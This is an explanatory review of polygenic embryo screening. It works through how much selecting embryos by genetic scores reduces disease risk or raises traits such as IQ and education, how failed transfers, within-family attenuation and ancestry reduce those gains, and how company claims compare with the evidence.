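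Comparisons between the highest and lowest scores were misleading customers before Nucleus entered the market. Among unrelated adults, about 10 percent of those in the lowest fifth of polygenic scores for education finish college, compared with 45 to 60 percent of those in the highest fifth. Turley and colleagues report that advocates of embryo selection invited parents to imagine choosing between two embryos, one from each group. A couple has less than a 3 percent chance of having exactly two viable embryos with one in each group.

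### How a small shift can halve the risk of a disease

A person either has a disease or does not, so the formula for height and IQ does not apply directly. Researchers usually apply it to liability, the underlying risk described earlier, using the liability threshold model. In this model, liability is the sum of the polygenic score and everything else that affects the risk, including other genes, environment and chance. It follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people whose liability is above a threshold have the disease. Researchers set the threshold to match the share of the population with the disease, so for a disease that affects 5 percent of people, the threshold is 1.645.

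Suppose a couple has five embryos and a score that explains 10 percent of the variance in liability. They choose the embryo with the lowest score.

1. The standard deviation of the scores among their embryos is √(0.10/2) = 0.22.
2. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 × 0.22 = 0.26 below the mean.
3. The chosen embryo's liability therefore has a mean of −0.26. Its standard deviation falls slightly, to 0.986, because the lowest scores of different couples vary less than the scores of random embryos do.
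4. The threshold is now (1.645 + 0.26) / 0.986 = 1.93 standard deviations above the mean. About 2.7 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The child's risk falls from 5 percent to 2.7 percent. The relative reduction is 47 percent and the absolute reduction is 2.3 percentage points.

A shift of 0.26 standard deviations would be worth 3.9 points on an IQ test, but here it nearly halves the risk because most people who have the disease are only just above the threshold. In this example, 43 percent of them are within 0.26 standard deviations of it. Lencz and colleagues give a similar example in which selecting on a score adds 2.5 IQ points on average and doctors diagnose an impairment below 70. About a third of the people with a diagnosis have an IQ between 67.5 and 70, so an extra 2.5 points would lift them above the cutoff.

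Several of the same researchers called the utility of screening "limited" in 2019 and reported large risk reductions in 2021. The two results are consistent because both follow from the same modest shift in the underlying trait. The value of the risk reductions to a family depends partly on whether the disease threshold marks a real difference in health.

No one can yet compare these predictions with the health of adults who were selected as embryos. In the closest test so far, Lencz and colleagues paired real adults into virtual couples and simulated their children. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score out of five cut the predicted risk of schizophrenia and of Crohn's disease by up to about 45 percent, slightly less than the theory implied. Because the virtual children had no medical records, the researchers estimated each child's risk from its score, using the relationship between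 score and disease in the real adults. The exercise therefore supports the assumptions about how scores vary within families, but it could not test whether siblings with lower scores are less likely to develop the disease.

### Choosing the lowest risk or avoiding the highest

Parents might prefer to rule out embryos at unusually high risk, then pick from the rest at random or let the embryologist choose. In the first published case of polygenic embryo screening, the company flagged embryos whose scores were in the top 2 percent of the population. Lencz and colleagues compared this strategy, which they call high-risk exclusion, with choosing the embryo with the lowest score. The table shows both strategies for the disease in the example above, with a prevalence of 5 percent and an R² of 10 percent.

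| How the couple chooses | Child's risk | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.0% | – |
| At random among five, after excluding the top 2% of scores | 4.8% | 4% |
| Lowest score of two | 3.7% | 26% |
| Lowest score of three | 3.2% | 36% |
| Lowest score of five | 2.7% | 47% |
| Lowest score of ten | 2.2% | 57% |

Excluding embryos with very high risk scores does little for two reasons. First, more than nine in ten couples with five embryos have none in the top 2 percent of scores, so the test does not affect their choice. Second, most people who get the disease do not have extreme scores. In this example, people in the top 2 percent have a risk of about 18 percent, but they account for only about 7 percent of all cases.

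Lencz and colleagues found that a stricter cutoff helps only until it excludes somewhere between the top quarter and the top half of scores. Even with an R² of 30 percent, which they consider the highest realistic value for the foreseeable future, excluding the top 2 percent would cut the risk of a disease with 5 percent prevalence by only 9 percent. For a disease with 1 percent prevalence, the same exclusion would cut the risk by 20 percent, while choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would cut it by about 80 percent.

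*What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary on these results, argues that well-informed parents are unlikely to use the test. It predicts that most parents will want to avoid disease but will object to picking the "best" embryo, which is the strategy that works. It adds that parents cannot choose a best embryo once they have to trade off the risks of several diseases. The customers GeneSmith describes do not seem to share the objection, since most of them choose the best embryo on one or two measures. But for every other disease they only rule out embryos at very high risk, so they can expect only a small benefit. A couple who choose mainly by IQ would get most of the expected IQ gain but little protection from diabetes, unless IQ and diabetes risk are genetically correlated.

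### Half the risk of a rare disease

The absolute benefit of a relative risk reduction depends on the starting risk. In its 2025 press release *Genomics Goes Public*, Nucleus advertised a "greater than 50% risk reduction" with five embryos. Halving the risk would lower it by half a percentage point for a disease that affects 1 percent of people, and by ten percentage points for one that affects 20 percent.

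The table gives three published estimates. The last column is the number of couples who would have to use the test to prevent one case, calculated as 1 divided by the absolute reduction.

| Disease | Starting risk | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Couples per case prevented | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 52% | About 0.5 points | About 200 | Lencz and colleagues |
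| Type 1 diabetes | 0.34% | 35% | 0.12 points | About 830 | Turley and colleagues |
| Type 2 diabetes | Over 20% | 43% | Over 8 points | About 12 | Lencz and colleagues |

For schizophrenia, a random embryo has a 99 percent chance of never developing the disease, and the lowest-scoring embryo has a 99.5 percent chance. The estimate for type 2 diabetes assumed a score that explains 17 percent of the variance in liability. Such a score was hypothetical in 2021, but Herasight now reports one that explains 21 percent.

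The relative reduction is largest for rare diseases, because a small shift in liability moves a larger share of cases below the disease threshold. Turley and colleagues found that the absolute reduction is largest when the starting risk is 50 percent, so couples with a family history get a larger absolute reduction from the test. Lencz and colleagues modeled a disease with 5 percent prevalence when one parent has it. A random embryo's risk is 10 percent, and choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos reduces it to 5.8 percent. This 42 percent relative reduction is slightly smaller than the average couple's, but the absolute reduction is nearly twice as large.

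The relative risk reduction depends little on the parents' own scores. Lencz and colleagues calculated it separately for couples across the whole range of scores, and for most couples it was close to the average. The large average reductions therefore do not come from a few couples with unusual genes.

### What failed transfers do to the estimates

These figures all assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. About half of transfers fail even when the embryo has normal chromosomes, and the couple then moves on to the embryo with the next-best score. The gain from selection therefore depends on how many of the embryos could become a child, which nobody knows when the couple chooses.

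Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, built a free online calculator that allows for this. Two of its four authors, Todd Lencz and Shai Carmi, also worked on the 2019 and 2021 papers, so they are correcting their own earlier estimates. An obvious shortcut would be to multiply the number of embryos by the birth rate and put the result into the old formula. They prove that this overstates the benefit:

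RRR(E(N)) ≥ E(RRR(N))

N is the number of embryos that would lead to a birth, RRR(N) is the relative risk reduction with that number, and E means the average. The left side is the reduction at the average N, and the right side is the average of the reductions that couples get.

The inequality holds because each additional embryo adds less benefit as N grows. Suppose half of couples have one embryo that would lead to a birth and half have three, so that the average is two. In the example with 5 percent prevalence, a couple with two such embryos can reduce the risk by 26 percent. But couples with one have no choice and get no reduction, while couples with three get 36 percent, so the average reduction across all couples is 18 percent.

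Klausner and colleagues found that the overstatement is substantial until a cycle yields an average of about four or five potential births. Many cycles yield fewer. One of their worked examples is a couple in which one partner has schizophrenia. It makes these assumptions:

- 0.87 percent of the population has the disease, and its heritability is 81 percent.
- The score explains 7 percent of the variance in liability.
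- The couple gets four embryos with normal chromosomes on average, and the actual number varies at random.
- Each transfer has a 50 percent chance of leading to a birth.

Choosing by the score reduces the child's risk from 7.95 percent to 6.43 percent. The relative reduction is 19 percent, less than half of the 52 percent that Lencz and colleagues calculated for an average couple with five embryos, each certain to result in a birth if transferred. The absolute reduction is 1.5 percentage points, about three times the reduction in their calculation, because this family's starting risk is so much higher. About 66 such couples would have to use the test to prevent one case.

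The low number of potential births explains much of the difference. Under these assumptions, a cycle produces two on average. Among cycles that produce at least one, 31 percent produce exactly one, and in those cases the scores make no difference to which child is born. About 6 percent produce five or more. If couples pooled the embryos from three cycles before choosing, about 72 percent would have at least five potential births, but they would have to go through and pay for two more egg retrievals.

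The benefit can be larger when a family's risk is high and the score is accurate. In another of the worked examples, a couple already has a child with type 1 diabetes, and their own scores for the disease are in the top 5 and top 15 percent. They have five embryos, and the score explains 25 percent of the variance in liability. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduces the next child's risk from 4.45 to 2.24 percent. This reduction of 2.2 percentage points is about 18 times what Turley and colleagues found for the same disease in the general population.

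In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 1,722 embryos from 310 cycles at a Chinese fertility hospital. The couples were all testing for a single-gene disorder. Such patients usually have more usable embryos than others who have embryos tested, but only 55 percent of the cycles produced three or more that doctors could transfer.

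The researchers then simulated choosing embryos by a breast cancer score instead of by their appearance under the microscope, the usual method. The chosen embryo's score averaged 12 percentile points lower, or 10 points lower when they also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes. The standard model predicts a shift of about 12 points with two embryos to choose from and about 17 with three.

Klausner and colleagues reviewed the companies' own calculators, from Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Herasight, and found that all three assume the transferred embryo will be born. Genomic Prediction's calculator also uses data on unrelated adults, whose scores vary more than those of siblings. For a continuous trait, that mistake alone would inflate the expected gain by 41 percent.

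## How much predictive power survives among siblings?

The formula for expected gain uses a score's accuracy among siblings, but most published accuracy figures come from unrelated people. A score is less useful among siblings because their scores have only half the variance of unrelated people's scores. A given difference in score may also predict a smaller difference in the trait, because some of what the model learned from unrelated people was not an effect of their own genes.

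The halved variance affects all traits about equally, but the loss of predictive strength among siblings ranges from almost nothing for many diseases to half or more for education. A diabetes score and an education score with the same published accuracy could therefore give couples very different benefits.

### Population effects and direct effects

Suppose researchers rescale a score X and a trait Y so that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the population. Across unrelated people, they fit a straight line:

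Y = βX + error

β is the population effect. If it is 0.3, people whose scores are one standard deviation higher have on average 0.3 standard deviations more of the trait. The square of β is the variance explained, here 9 percent. For two siblings in the same family, the researchers fit the differences:

Y₁ − Y₂ = δ(X₁ − X₂) + error

δ is the direct effect. If δ/β is 1, a gap in score means as much between siblings as between strangers. If it is 0, the score is worthless for choosing an embryo. Within-family attenuation is the amount by which δ/β falls below 1.

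Written with the direct effect, the formula for a trait such as IQ becomes:

expected gain = i_n × δ × √(1/2) × SD

The factor √(1/2) accounts for the halved variance, and δ accounts for any loss of predictive strength. With five embryos and an IQ score that explains 10 percent of the variance among unrelated people, the gain is 3.9 points if δ equals β and 1.9 points if δ is half of β. Halving δ halves the gain but cuts the variance explained from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, because the variance explained depends on the square of δ.

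### Why scores predict better among strangers

One source of the extra signal is population structure. Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, give the example of living conditions in northern England that raise the risk of a disease. A model trained on British data could then give weight to variants that are common among people of northern ancestry but do not affect the disease. Like the schooling variant described earlier, these variants cannot show which of two siblings is at higher risk.

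The usual correction is to add principal components to the GWAS. *Within-family validation of polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (2025) varied the number of components for four diseases and for education, and found that adding more did not consistently reduce the loss of predictive power among siblings. Mixed models, another standard correction, added little.

Parents' genes can also affect children through how the parents raise them. Suppose each copy of a variant adds one month of schooling for the person who carries it, and each copy in either parent adds another month through that parent's child-rearing. A child with one more copy has parents with, on average, one more copy between them, so a GWAS of unrelated people would estimate an effect of two months per copy. But siblings have the same parents, so if one has an extra copy, the expected difference between them is one month,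 and δ/β for this variant is 0.5.

The third source is assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. If tall people marry tall people, a child who inherits a height variant on chromosome 3 from a tall father is more likely than average to inherit another on chromosome 8 from a tall mother. The GWAS estimate for each variant therefore includes part of the other's effect. Siblings inherit the two chromosomes independently, so a sibling who gets the chromosome 3 variant is no more likely than the others to get the chromosome 8 variant. The extra signal is genetic in this case, but it cannot help rank embryos.

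Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, object to calling these between-family signals bias. Differences between families are useful to a school that wants to know which children in the population are likely to have trouble learning to read, but not to a couple choosing among their own embryos.

### From 1.55 years of schooling to 0.53

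Turley and colleagues calculated how these losses affect the expected gain in education from choosing the best of ten embryos. The third row of the table, which is not in their paper, shows what the gain would be if the halved variance were the only difference between siblings and strangers.

| Assumption | Gain in years of education |
|---|---|
| Ten unrelated people like those in the research | 1.55 |
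| Allowing for a different environment | 1.36 |
| Also halving the variance of the scores (1.36 / √2) | 0.96 |
| Ten embryos of one couple | 0.53 |

The adjustment for environment assumes a correlation of 0.87 between the genetic influences on education in the people studied and those in the children of IVF patients. Halving the variance then removes 0.40 years, leaving 0.96, and the remaining within-family losses remove another 0.43, leaving 0.53. If weaker prediction explained all of this last loss, δ/β would be 0.53/0.96, or 0.55. Some of the loss may instead come from assortative mating, which makes the scores of one couple's embryos vary even less relative to the population.

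A company that corrected only for the halved variance would therefore overstate the gain in education by about 80 percent.

### How researchers measure the direct effect

Regressing sibling differences on score differences needs few assumptions. Because chance decides which variants each sibling inherits, the comparison resembles a randomized experiment, as *Personality Genomics*, a 2025 review, explains. Researchers can also give every family its own baseline, called a family fixed effect:

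Y = δX + family baseline + error

The baseline accounts for everything that siblings share. With two siblings per family, this method gives essentially the same estimate as using the differences between them, and it also works for larger families.

Both methods need many families, especially for diseases, where only pairs in which one sibling is affected provide information. A more precise method adds the scores of the father (F) and mother (M) to the regression:

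Y = δX + α(F + M) + family term + error

Among children whose parents have the same scores, differences in the children's own scores are due to chance, so δ again measures the direct effect. α measures how strongly the parents' scores predict the child's trait beyond what the child inherited. If people choose partners at random, β = δ + α. Estimates like α reflect assortative mating and population structure as well as parenting, according to *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, a paper on a large Norwegian family study.

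Few people in UK Biobank have a parent in the data, so researchers often have to infer the parents' DNA. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* (Young, Nehzati and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program for this called snipar. At any place in the genome, two parents have four copies between them. Two siblings share both of their copies a quarter of the time, one copy half of the time and neither copy a quarter of the time, so their DNA contains two, three or four of the parental copies, and three on average. The program works out which stretches the siblings share and fills in the missing parental copies with their expected values.

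These methods usually assume that siblings do not affect one another. *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* (Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption for ADHD and school performance in Norway. A child's score may change a sibling's trait by η per unit, for example because a studious child helps a brother with homework. The difference between the siblings' traits then depends on δ − η instead of the direct effect δ. The comparison therefore understates the direct effect if siblings help each other, and overstates it if they compete for attention or one reacts against the other.

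### Most disease scores lose little

Most of the evidence on diseases comes from companies that sell the scores. Lello and colleagues, whose affiliations include Genomic Prediction, tested how often the affected sibling had the higher risk score in UK Biobank sibling pairs where only one had a disease. Guessing would be right half of the time. For type 2 diabetes, the affected sibling had the higher score in 59.5 percent of pairs, compared with 62.0 percent when they paired unrelated people. The figures were 62.7 and 64.5 percent for high blood pressure, and 65.8 and 69.9 percent for an underactive thyroid. Siblings' scores are closer together than those of unrelated people, so some decline would be likely even if δ equaled β.

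The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that the scores identify the affected sibling "about 70–90% of the time". This figure applies only to pairs in which one sibling's score is in the top few percent and the other's is in the normal range. Only 37 of the 1,594 pairs with one diabetic sibling met that condition.

Herasight criticizes Genomic Prediction's approach as nonstandard and hard to translate into risks for embryos. Herasight's own test infers the parents' scores, using a method developed by Alexander Young, who works for the company. Moore and colleagues reported that 16 of Herasight's 17 disease scores predicted as well within families as among unrelated people. The exception was osteoporosis, for which Herasight says the predictions need to be adjusted downward.

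Nucleus reports a similar result. Cordogan and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, tested scores on 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families, and eight of the nine performed about as well as in the general population. Orchid gives its figures disease by disease. Bechor, in *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families*, used snipar on 24,879 UK Biobank families and found these ratios:

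| Condition | People with it in the family sample | δ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 2,719 | 1.04 |
| Breast cancer | 1,881 | 0.99 |
| Prostate cancer | 1,182 | 0.98 |
| Coronary artery disease | 2,003 | 0.97 |
| Severe obesity | 728 | 0.93 |
| Major depression | 624 | 0.92 |

The table leaves out Orchid's ratio of 0.93 for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, because the effects and error margins listed beside it are identical to those for depression. This is probably a copying error.

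Agreement among these four companies is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies. Genomic Prediction and Orchid both used UK Biobank siblings, and Nucleus appears to have done the same, judging by its number of families. All four also have an interest in finding no loss. Even so, their results fit Turley and colleagues' expectation that the loss would be greatest for cognitive and behavioral traits.

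A study that finds no loss may also be too imprecise to rule one out. For depression, Orchid's estimate of δ is 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.41, while β is 0.28. Even if we ignore the uncertainty in β, the true ratio δ/β could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5.

There is even less evidence for schizophrenia, which many customers want to avoid. Orchid sells scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder but did not test them on siblings because UK Biobank has so few people with either. Only 1,376 of its white British participants have schizophrenia. If they are as likely as people with diabetes to be in the family sample, about 120 of them are in it. Turkheimer notes in *The New Eugenics Companies* that accuracy within families is unknown for most psychiatric conditions. The schizophrenia risk reductions in the previous section assume that δ equals β.

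Genomic Prediction's evidence for several diseases is weak too. According to Herasight, a 2022 paper by Genomic Prediction tested an overall health index on siblings and found no statistically significant reduction in risk for 11 of the index's 20 diseases. Genomic Prediction continued to sell scores for some of them, including breast cancer and schizophrenia. Herasight takes this as evidence that the tests do not work, but a useful score could also fail to show a significant reduction when few siblings are affected.

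### Why education and intelligence lose more

Disease scores probably lose less because all three sources of extra signal are weaker for them. Parents' education affects their choice of partner, where the family lives and how much schooling the children get. People do not choose partners by their risk of prostate cancer, and a parent's variants for it do little to change how the child grows up. Lin and colleagues cite correlations between spouses of about 0.50 for years of education and 0.40 for cognitive ability, but only 0.15 for psychiatric problems. In their data, a family's socioeconomic status correlates at 0.27 on average with cognitive and educational traits, while an earlier analysis found only 0.05 for psychiatric symptoms.

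Researchers measured the loss in 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins from England and Wales who had been followed from childhood to their mid-twenties. Fraternal twins are genetically like other full siblings, but they are the same age, so age differences don't add noise. For general cognitive ability, the score's effect was 0.20 among unrelated children and 0.12 between twins. In early adulthood, it was 0.30 among unrelated people and 0.15 between twins. The score predicted ability better as the participants grew up, but about half of its strength still came from differences between families.

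The table compares these results with those of Lello and colleagues and with Herasight's test of its own cognitive score. Each figure is a score's predictive strength between siblings as a share of its predictive strength among unrelated people.

| Trait | Lello and colleagues, UK Biobank | Lin and colleagues, adult twins | Herasight, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 89% | 87% | – |
| BMI | 79% | 76% | – |
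| Cognitive ability | 63% | 51% | 88% |
| Years of education | 35% | 58% | – |

Herasight's figure comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). In 4,642 pairs of UK Biobank siblings, β was 0.406 and δ was 0.355, for a ratio of 0.876. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.97. The company also tested 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10 and found a ratio of 0.96, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

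With ten embryos to choose from, the twins' δ of 0.15 implies an expected gain of about 2.5 IQ points, while Herasight's 0.355 implies 5.8. Part of the difference is that Herasight's score is stronger to begin with. If it lost half its strength within families, as the twins' score did, the expected gain would be 3.3 points.

Chance alone probably does not explain why the ratios for cognitive ability differ so much. The adult twin estimate has a wide margin of error, but the estimates for the same twins in childhood and adolescence were similar, at 60 and 52 percent. The difference may come partly from who took part, since the twins are representative of British families with children of their age, whereas UK Biobank consists of volunteers. If volunteers come from a narrower range of homes, less of a score's predictive power in that sample would come from differences between families, and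 δ/β would be higher.

The method matters as well. Lello and colleagues used the same brief UK Biobank test as Herasight and a similar number of sibling pairs, yet their figure is 63 percent. They report the correlation between siblings' score differences and trait differences, which is not the same as δ. If r is the correlation between siblings' results on the trait, then:

correlation between differences = δ / √(2(1 − r))

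The two are equal only if r is 0.5. If siblings' results on the brief test correlated at 0.3, for example, 63 percent would correspond to a δ/β of about 74 percent. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (2024) found the same kind of problem in simulations, which showed that the variance a score explains between siblings can overstate or understate direct effects, depending on how similar the siblings' environments are.

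The scores also differ. Herasight has not published exactly how it built its cognitive score, so outsiders cannot tell whether better training data or some other choice reduced the loss. Herasight's high ratio applies to that score and may not hold for a competitor's.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether family circumstances could explain the loss in predictive power. When they controlled for parents' education, occupation and income, the average effect of the scores on cognitive and educational traits fell from 0.24 to 0.17 among unrelated people but stayed at 0.13 between twins. The average ratio of the twin effect to the effect among unrelated people rose from 57 to 78 percent. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because parents' education is a large part of socioeconomic status and is also what the education score predicts.

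### Gusev's ceiling and the companies' reply

Gusev argues that even a perfect score would achieve little for education or IQ. The argument relies on *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022), which pooled data on about 178,000 siblings from 19 cohorts. From its results, Gusev infers that even with unlimited training data, a score built from common variants could explain, within families, at most 4 percent of the variance in education and 14 percent in IQ. With ten embryos, scores at those limits would add about 10 months of schooling and the 6 IQ points mentioned earlier. The scores available when Gusev was writing explained 3.3 percent for education and 4.9 percent for IQ, and the IQ score would have added about 3.5 points.

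Herasight's result is compatible with that ceiling when both refer to test scores, since 0.355 squared is 12.6 percent, just below 14. The company replies that short tests measure ability imprecisely, which makes both the polygenic score's accuracy and the ceiling look lower than they are. After correcting for this, it puts δ at 0.456, or 21 percent of the variance and a gain of about 7.4 points. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the correction is right and on how well the tests measure what parents want.

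Gusev raises another objection that the correction does not address. Using 39,614 people in UK Biobank, Young and colleagues found that direct effects correlated with the effects from an ordinary GWAS at 0.74 for education but only 0.49 for cognitive ability. They also found a correlation of −0.59 between variants' direct effects on cognitive ability and the effects associated with the parents' copies. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a person's own cognitive ability tend to be associated with lower ability in that person's children.

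Neither Gusev nor the researchers think that is the most likely explanation. Young and colleagues suggested that the correlation arose because some kinds of people are more likely than others to join UK Biobank. When they simulated strong selection of this sort on a trait with no real correlation between the two kinds of effect, they got a correlation of −0.26, less than half the size of the one they had observed. Gusev concludes that unknown confounding remains in the data. If so, it could also affect Herasight's ratio, which comes from the same biobank.

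### Training on families instead

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by training scores on differences within families, which Howe and colleagues used to estimate the effects of individual variants. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (2024) describes another design, which compares the variants parents passed on with those they did not. A variant that the child did not inherit can predict the child's trait only through the home, ancestry or some other indirect route. Subtracting its effect from that of the inherited variant leaves the direct effect, if the parents' and child's variants do not interact.

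To estimate a variant's effect as precisely as a GWAS of unrelated people does, a study of sibling pairs needs 4(1 − r) times as many participants, where r is again the correlation between siblings on the trait. That is twice as many if r is 0.5 and three times as many if r is 0.25. The 178,000 siblings in Howe and colleagues' study therefore give about the same precision as 60,000 to 90,000 unrelated people, far fewer than the 1.75 million or so people on whom Herasight trained its diabetes score.

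An ordinary score can therefore be the better choice even if it loses half its strength among siblings. Suppose accuracy grows as N/(N + b), the pattern described earlier, and b is 1 million for some trait. A score trained on 1.5 million unrelated people would reach 60 percent of the maximum variance explained. If δ/β is 0.5, it would reach 15 percent among siblings. A score trained on family data with as much information as data from 80,000 unrelated people would have no such loss but reach only 7 percent, assuming the same maximum. To match the ordinary score, researchers would need about 350,000 to 530,000 siblings. For most diseases, the ordinary score seems to lose little among siblings, so training on families instead would mainly reduce accuracy.

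Recent studies have mostly used families to test scores rather than train them. *Genetic associations with educational fields* (2025) built scores for what people study, then controlled for the parents' inferred scores in a sample of 17,705 people. It found no significant loss of predictive power, which suggests that not every educational trait behaves like years of schooling. But even the best score explained only about 0.5 percent of the differences between people, so a moderate loss would have been hard to detect.

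Herasight, Nucleus and Orchid also train their disease scores on population studies and use families to check them. If a score turns out to be weaker within families, the company can multiply the predicted differences between embryos by δ/β. This makes the predictions more realistic but doesn't change how the embryos rank on that trait, so any mistakes in the ranking remain. The adjustment can still change a couple's decision when they weigh several traits. Without it, a score that loses half its strength within families would count for twice as much as it should against one that loses nothing.

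## How well do the scores work across ancestries and environments?

Fewer than 14 percent of the people in genome-wide association studies are of non-European ancestry (Alemu, Young and colleagues, *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, 2025). Scores trained on these studies usually predict less well for people of non-European ancestry, and the drop in accuracy is largest for people of African ancestry. Accuracy also varies with age, sex and social status among people of the same ancestry. It may also differ for children who grow up decades after the adults in the training data.

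### One marker in two populations

In the earlier example, each copy of variant A adds 1 millimeter of height, variant B has no effect, and the laboratory measures only B. A and B have a correlation of 0.8 in the training population, so B gets a weight of 0.8 millimeters.

Now suppose that A has the same effect in a second population and both variants are just as common there, but the correlation between them is only 0.2. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, so these correlations drift apart in populations that have long been separate. The table shows what happens when a parent in each population has one copy of B and the company ranks the embryos by B.

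| | Training population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variation due to A that the score captures | 64% | 4% |
| Predicted advantage of an embryo with B | 0.8 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Actual average advantage | 0.8 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Ranking is correct | 81% of parents | 36% of parents |
| Embryos do not differ at A | 18% | 48% |
| Ranking is backwards | 1% | 16% |

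The company's report would look the same in both populations, although the benefit in the second is only a quarter as large.

Accuracy falls further because some variants are more common in one population than in another. If half of all chromosomes in a population carry A, the variance in the number of copies is 0.5. If only 5 percent carry it, the variance is 0.095, so A explains about a fifth as much of the variation in height, even when the laboratory measures it directly. GWAS are best at detecting variants that are common in the population they study, so the variants in a score tend to explain more of the variation in that population than in others.

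Other variants are missing from the score because a British study cannot estimate the effect of a variant that nobody in Britain carries. Coop (2019), in *Reading tea leaves?*, gives the example of skin color. The variants that researchers identified in Europeans explain little of the variation worldwide and do not explain why East Asians have lighter skin than many other populations.

Finally, the same variant could have different effects in different populations, because of other genes or the environment. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) tested this in UK Biobank. Many participants of African ancestry also have some European ancestors, so their chromosomes contain stretches from both populations. The researchers compared how well an existing score worked in each kind of stretch, which let them separate the variants' effects from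 their correlations with nearby variants. For 47 of 53 traits, they estimated a correlation of 0.98, with a margin of 0.07, between effects in people of African and European ancestry. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, so the result does not show that effects would be as similar between people living in different environments, such as Lagos and London.

### How much accuracy is lost

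The first broad test, in 2019, covered 17 body and blood measurements in UK Biobank. Scores trained on Europeans explained 37 percent less variance in people of South Asian ancestry than in Europeans, 50 percent less in people of East Asian ancestry and 78 percent less in people of African ancestry.

In a larger 2022 analysis, researchers trained scores for 245 traits on about 391,000 UK Biobank participants of British ancestry, then tested the scores on participants of other ancestries. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and were measured in the same way, so differences between countries or laboratories could not explain the results. Klausner and colleagues use these figures to adjust for ancestry in their risk calculator.

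The expected gain depends on the square root of the variance explained, so it falls more slowly than the variance explained does. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain would remain if the loss of predictive strength among siblings were the same in every group.

| Ancestry | Variance explained, relative to British ancestry | Expected gain, relative to British ancestry |
|---|---|---|
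| Polish | 94% | 97% |
| Italian | 86% | 93% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 86% | 93% |
| Iranian | 72% | 85% |
| Indian | 65% | 80% |
| Chinese | 49% | 70% |
| Caribbean | 25% | 50% |
| Nigerian | 18% | 42% |

Some traits differ sharply from these averages. A score for lipoprotein(a), a blood fat that scores predict unusually well, correlated at about 0.75 with measured levels in people of British ancestry, but in people of Nigerian ancestry the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

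Accuracy declines gradually with genetic distance from the training sample, with no sharp drop between European and non-European ancestries. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.95 between distance and accuracy, averaged over 84 traits. Among patients of European ancestry in Los Angeles, scores were 14 percent less accurate for the tenth genetically farthest from the British training sample than for the closest tenth. Accuracy for the farthest tenth was about the same as for the closest tenth of Hispanic patients.

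Genetic distance predicts accuracy much less well for individuals than for groups. In *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that individual prediction errors vary widely and that genetic distance explains little of this variation, about as much as measures of social and economic position do. For several immune-related traits, accuracy dropped almost to zero at moderate distances. The trend can also depend on how researchers measure accuracy. For type 2 diabetes, the score identified a larger share of the people who had the disease as distance increased.

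### Why the loss differs between traits

Alemu and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of accuracy comes from differences in linkage disequilibrium and variant frequency. They calculated the accuracy scores would keep if nothing else differed between the groups, then compared it with the accuracy they observed in UK Biobank. The columns of the table average over slightly different sets of traits.

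| Ancestry | Expected share of variance explained | Observed share | Share of the loss that the two differences account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 87% | 54% | 25% |
| East Asian | 79% | 31% | 33% |
| African | 36% | 28% | 83% |

The two differences account for most of the loss in people of African ancestry, which fits the finding that the effects themselves are similar, but they leave most of the loss in people of Asian ancestry unexplained. Alemu and colleagues suggest that the traits may be less heritable in the Asian-ancestry groups or that the variants may have different effects, but their samples were too small to settle the question.

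The loss is especially large for cognition and education. Scores for these traits kept only 12 percent of their variance explained in people of African ancestry, 15 percent in people of East Asian ancestry and 43 percent in people of South Asian ancestry. For blood measurements, the figures were 36, 62 and 65 percent. Education scores also lose the most predictive power among siblings, perhaps for the same reason. If a score partly reflects how British families live, that part may not carry over to families with a different history.

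One result supports this explanation. In people of African ancestry, an ordinary BMI score kept 5 percent of its explained variance, while a score trained on differences within families kept 34 percent. But BMI was the only one of 24 traits for which the improvement was clearly larger than expected by chance. Family-trained scores are also less accurate to begin with, and for 19 of the 24 traits they had no detectable predictive value in people of African ancestry.

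### What couples can expect

The expected gain of 0.53 years of education from selecting among ten embryos applies to parents of European ancestry. Turley and colleagues estimated gains of 0.40 years for parents of admixed American ancestry, 0.35 for East Asian ancestry and 0.23 for African ancestry, so a couple of African ancestry would pay the same price for less than half the expected gain.

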